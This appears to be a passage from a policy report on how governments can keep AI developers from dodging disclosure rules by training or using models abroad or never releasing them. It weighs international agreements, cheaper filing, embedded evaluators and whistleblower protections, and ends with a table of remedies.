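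In *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) assessed nine policy areas using four tests, one of which was whether companies could exploit differences between countries. They found strong benefits from international rules on overseeing cloud companies, evaluating models and monitoring incidents, but lower or mixed benefits from rules on distributing chips. This is fairly encouraging for disclosure, because countries could agree on what cloud companies must report, and on a common form for reporting incidents, without agreeing on who may buy which chips.

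Lancieri expects countries with similar interests to form clubs, but still expects harmonisation to be difficult because governments are competing to lead the technology. A country that suspects its rival of using an agreement to slow it down will be reluctant to sign.

Britain is about to test how much governments will accept. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

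So far the compact is only an aim. How well it discouraged offshoring would depend on whether "disclosure" included models used only inside a company, whether a country lost anything by ignoring it, and which countries joined. The United States, China and Japan belong to the G20, but Singapore and Malaysia, where many of the new data centres are, do not. Britain has no general AI law for its partners to copy, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

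### Making disclosure cheaper

A government can also give developers less reason to leave by reducing duplicate reporting. If four regulators each required a quarterly report in their own format, a developer would write 16 reports a year. One shared form would cut that to four. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that companies have asked for a single federal guideline to replace the separate state rules.

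Proposals differ on whether federal law should override state rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that differing state rules are costly and confusing and that one federal law should override them. The Senate draft that Stan described would have done so. ARI instead proposes that a company that meets a federal duty should count as having met any state duty that covers the same conduct and is no stricter. States could still demand more. This would eliminate duplicate paperwork but not differences between states, so a company facing a strict new law in one state would still have a reason to object.

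Confidential filing would also make disclosure less burdensome. ARI would keep most of each quarterly report secret, protect it from freedom-of-information requests and publish summaries only of the part on safety and oversight. It would never punish a company just for a truthful report. This would partly reassure developers who fear that an alarming disclosure will lead the government to intervene, but a report could still lead to an examination or an emergency order.

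Keeping a company's filings secret is much easier to defend than keeping the rules secret. In 2026 the White House shared its framework for reviewing AI models with technology companies but not with the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* objected that this shut out Congress, independent experts and the public. Fortune reported that the framework seemed to limit a company's use of its own model while the government evaluated it. If so, officials had found a way to deal with internal use, but outsiders could not judge whether it worked.

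Fixed deadlines probably matter more than either of these measures, because delay hurts a developer more than paperwork does. The FDA's 30-day limit for reviewing a new drug trial is a useful example. ARI applies a similar idea to emergencies, where a government order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. But a deadline helps only if the regulator has enough staff to meet it. Otherwise, the regulator will either let models through without proper review or object to everything on the last day.

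None of this would persuade a developer whose real aim is to keep officials from knowing what it has built.

### Witnesses inside the company

The best evidence about a model that is never released will come from people working inside the company that developed it. Since late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outsiders this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

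An evaluator with an employee's access could notice a model that the company had never announced, and it wouldn't matter much whether the servers were in California or Japan. But the public may not see what the evaluator sees. In a November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but readers had to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

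The arrangements are also voluntary, so a company can end them, and the companies that most need watching may never enter them. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups want compulsory independent audits both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one.

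Under ARI's blueprint, government examiners would do this work first, in teams modelled on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks. Private evaluators could join later. Developers would pay them through a fund that the regulator runs, no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and examiners would rotate. These precautions address the conflict of interest when a company chooses and pays its own inspector, but they don't solve the shortage of people who understand frontier models and would accept a government salary.

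Employees see more of a developer's work than any evaluator does, and Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations. California requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An accountant who notices large payments to an overseas data centre might not qualify. When Kwon and Casper reviewed New York's law in January 2026, they found no equivalent protection.

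Moving abroad weakens this check. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court held that an American law against retaliation didn't protect a man in Asia who had reported suspected corruption at a German company's Chinese subsidiary. Congress would have to write a new law so that it clearly covered the Tokyo office, and even then Japanese courts would handle most disputes over a Japanese employee's job.

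Still, the more useful an internal model is, the more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden model has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 5%. If 1,000 know, the chance is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A developer can keep the secret by giving very few people access, but then it gets much less out of the model, unless AI agents do most of the work.

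### The remedies against each escape

Evaluators and employees can reveal a hidden model, but officials can punish the company only if it had a duty to report the model. A company-based duty meets that condition, so combining it with reports from evaluators and employees is much stronger than either remedy by itself. The table assumes that a government adopts each remedy alone.

| Remedy | Train abroad | Use abroad | Never release |
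|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on sale | Strong, if the developer wants to sell in that market | Works late, when a related model goes on sale | Fails if the company sells nothing the model helped to make |
| Company-based duties | Strong, unless the parent company becomes foreign | Strong, with the same exception | Covers the model but relies on honest reports |
| Cloud reports and export conditions | Good for rented chips, weak for a developer's own | Can show heavy use but not its purpose | Same as for use abroad |
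| Certification of countries | Strong against small countries, weak against large ones | The same, if the common standard covers internal use | Helps only if the standard covers internal use |
| Cheaper and faster filing | Weakens the motive | Weakens the motive | Does little if the motive is secrecy |
| Evaluators and protected employees | Good, if their access covers foreign sites | Weaker, because foreign staff may lack protection | The best source of evidence, but no duty to report |
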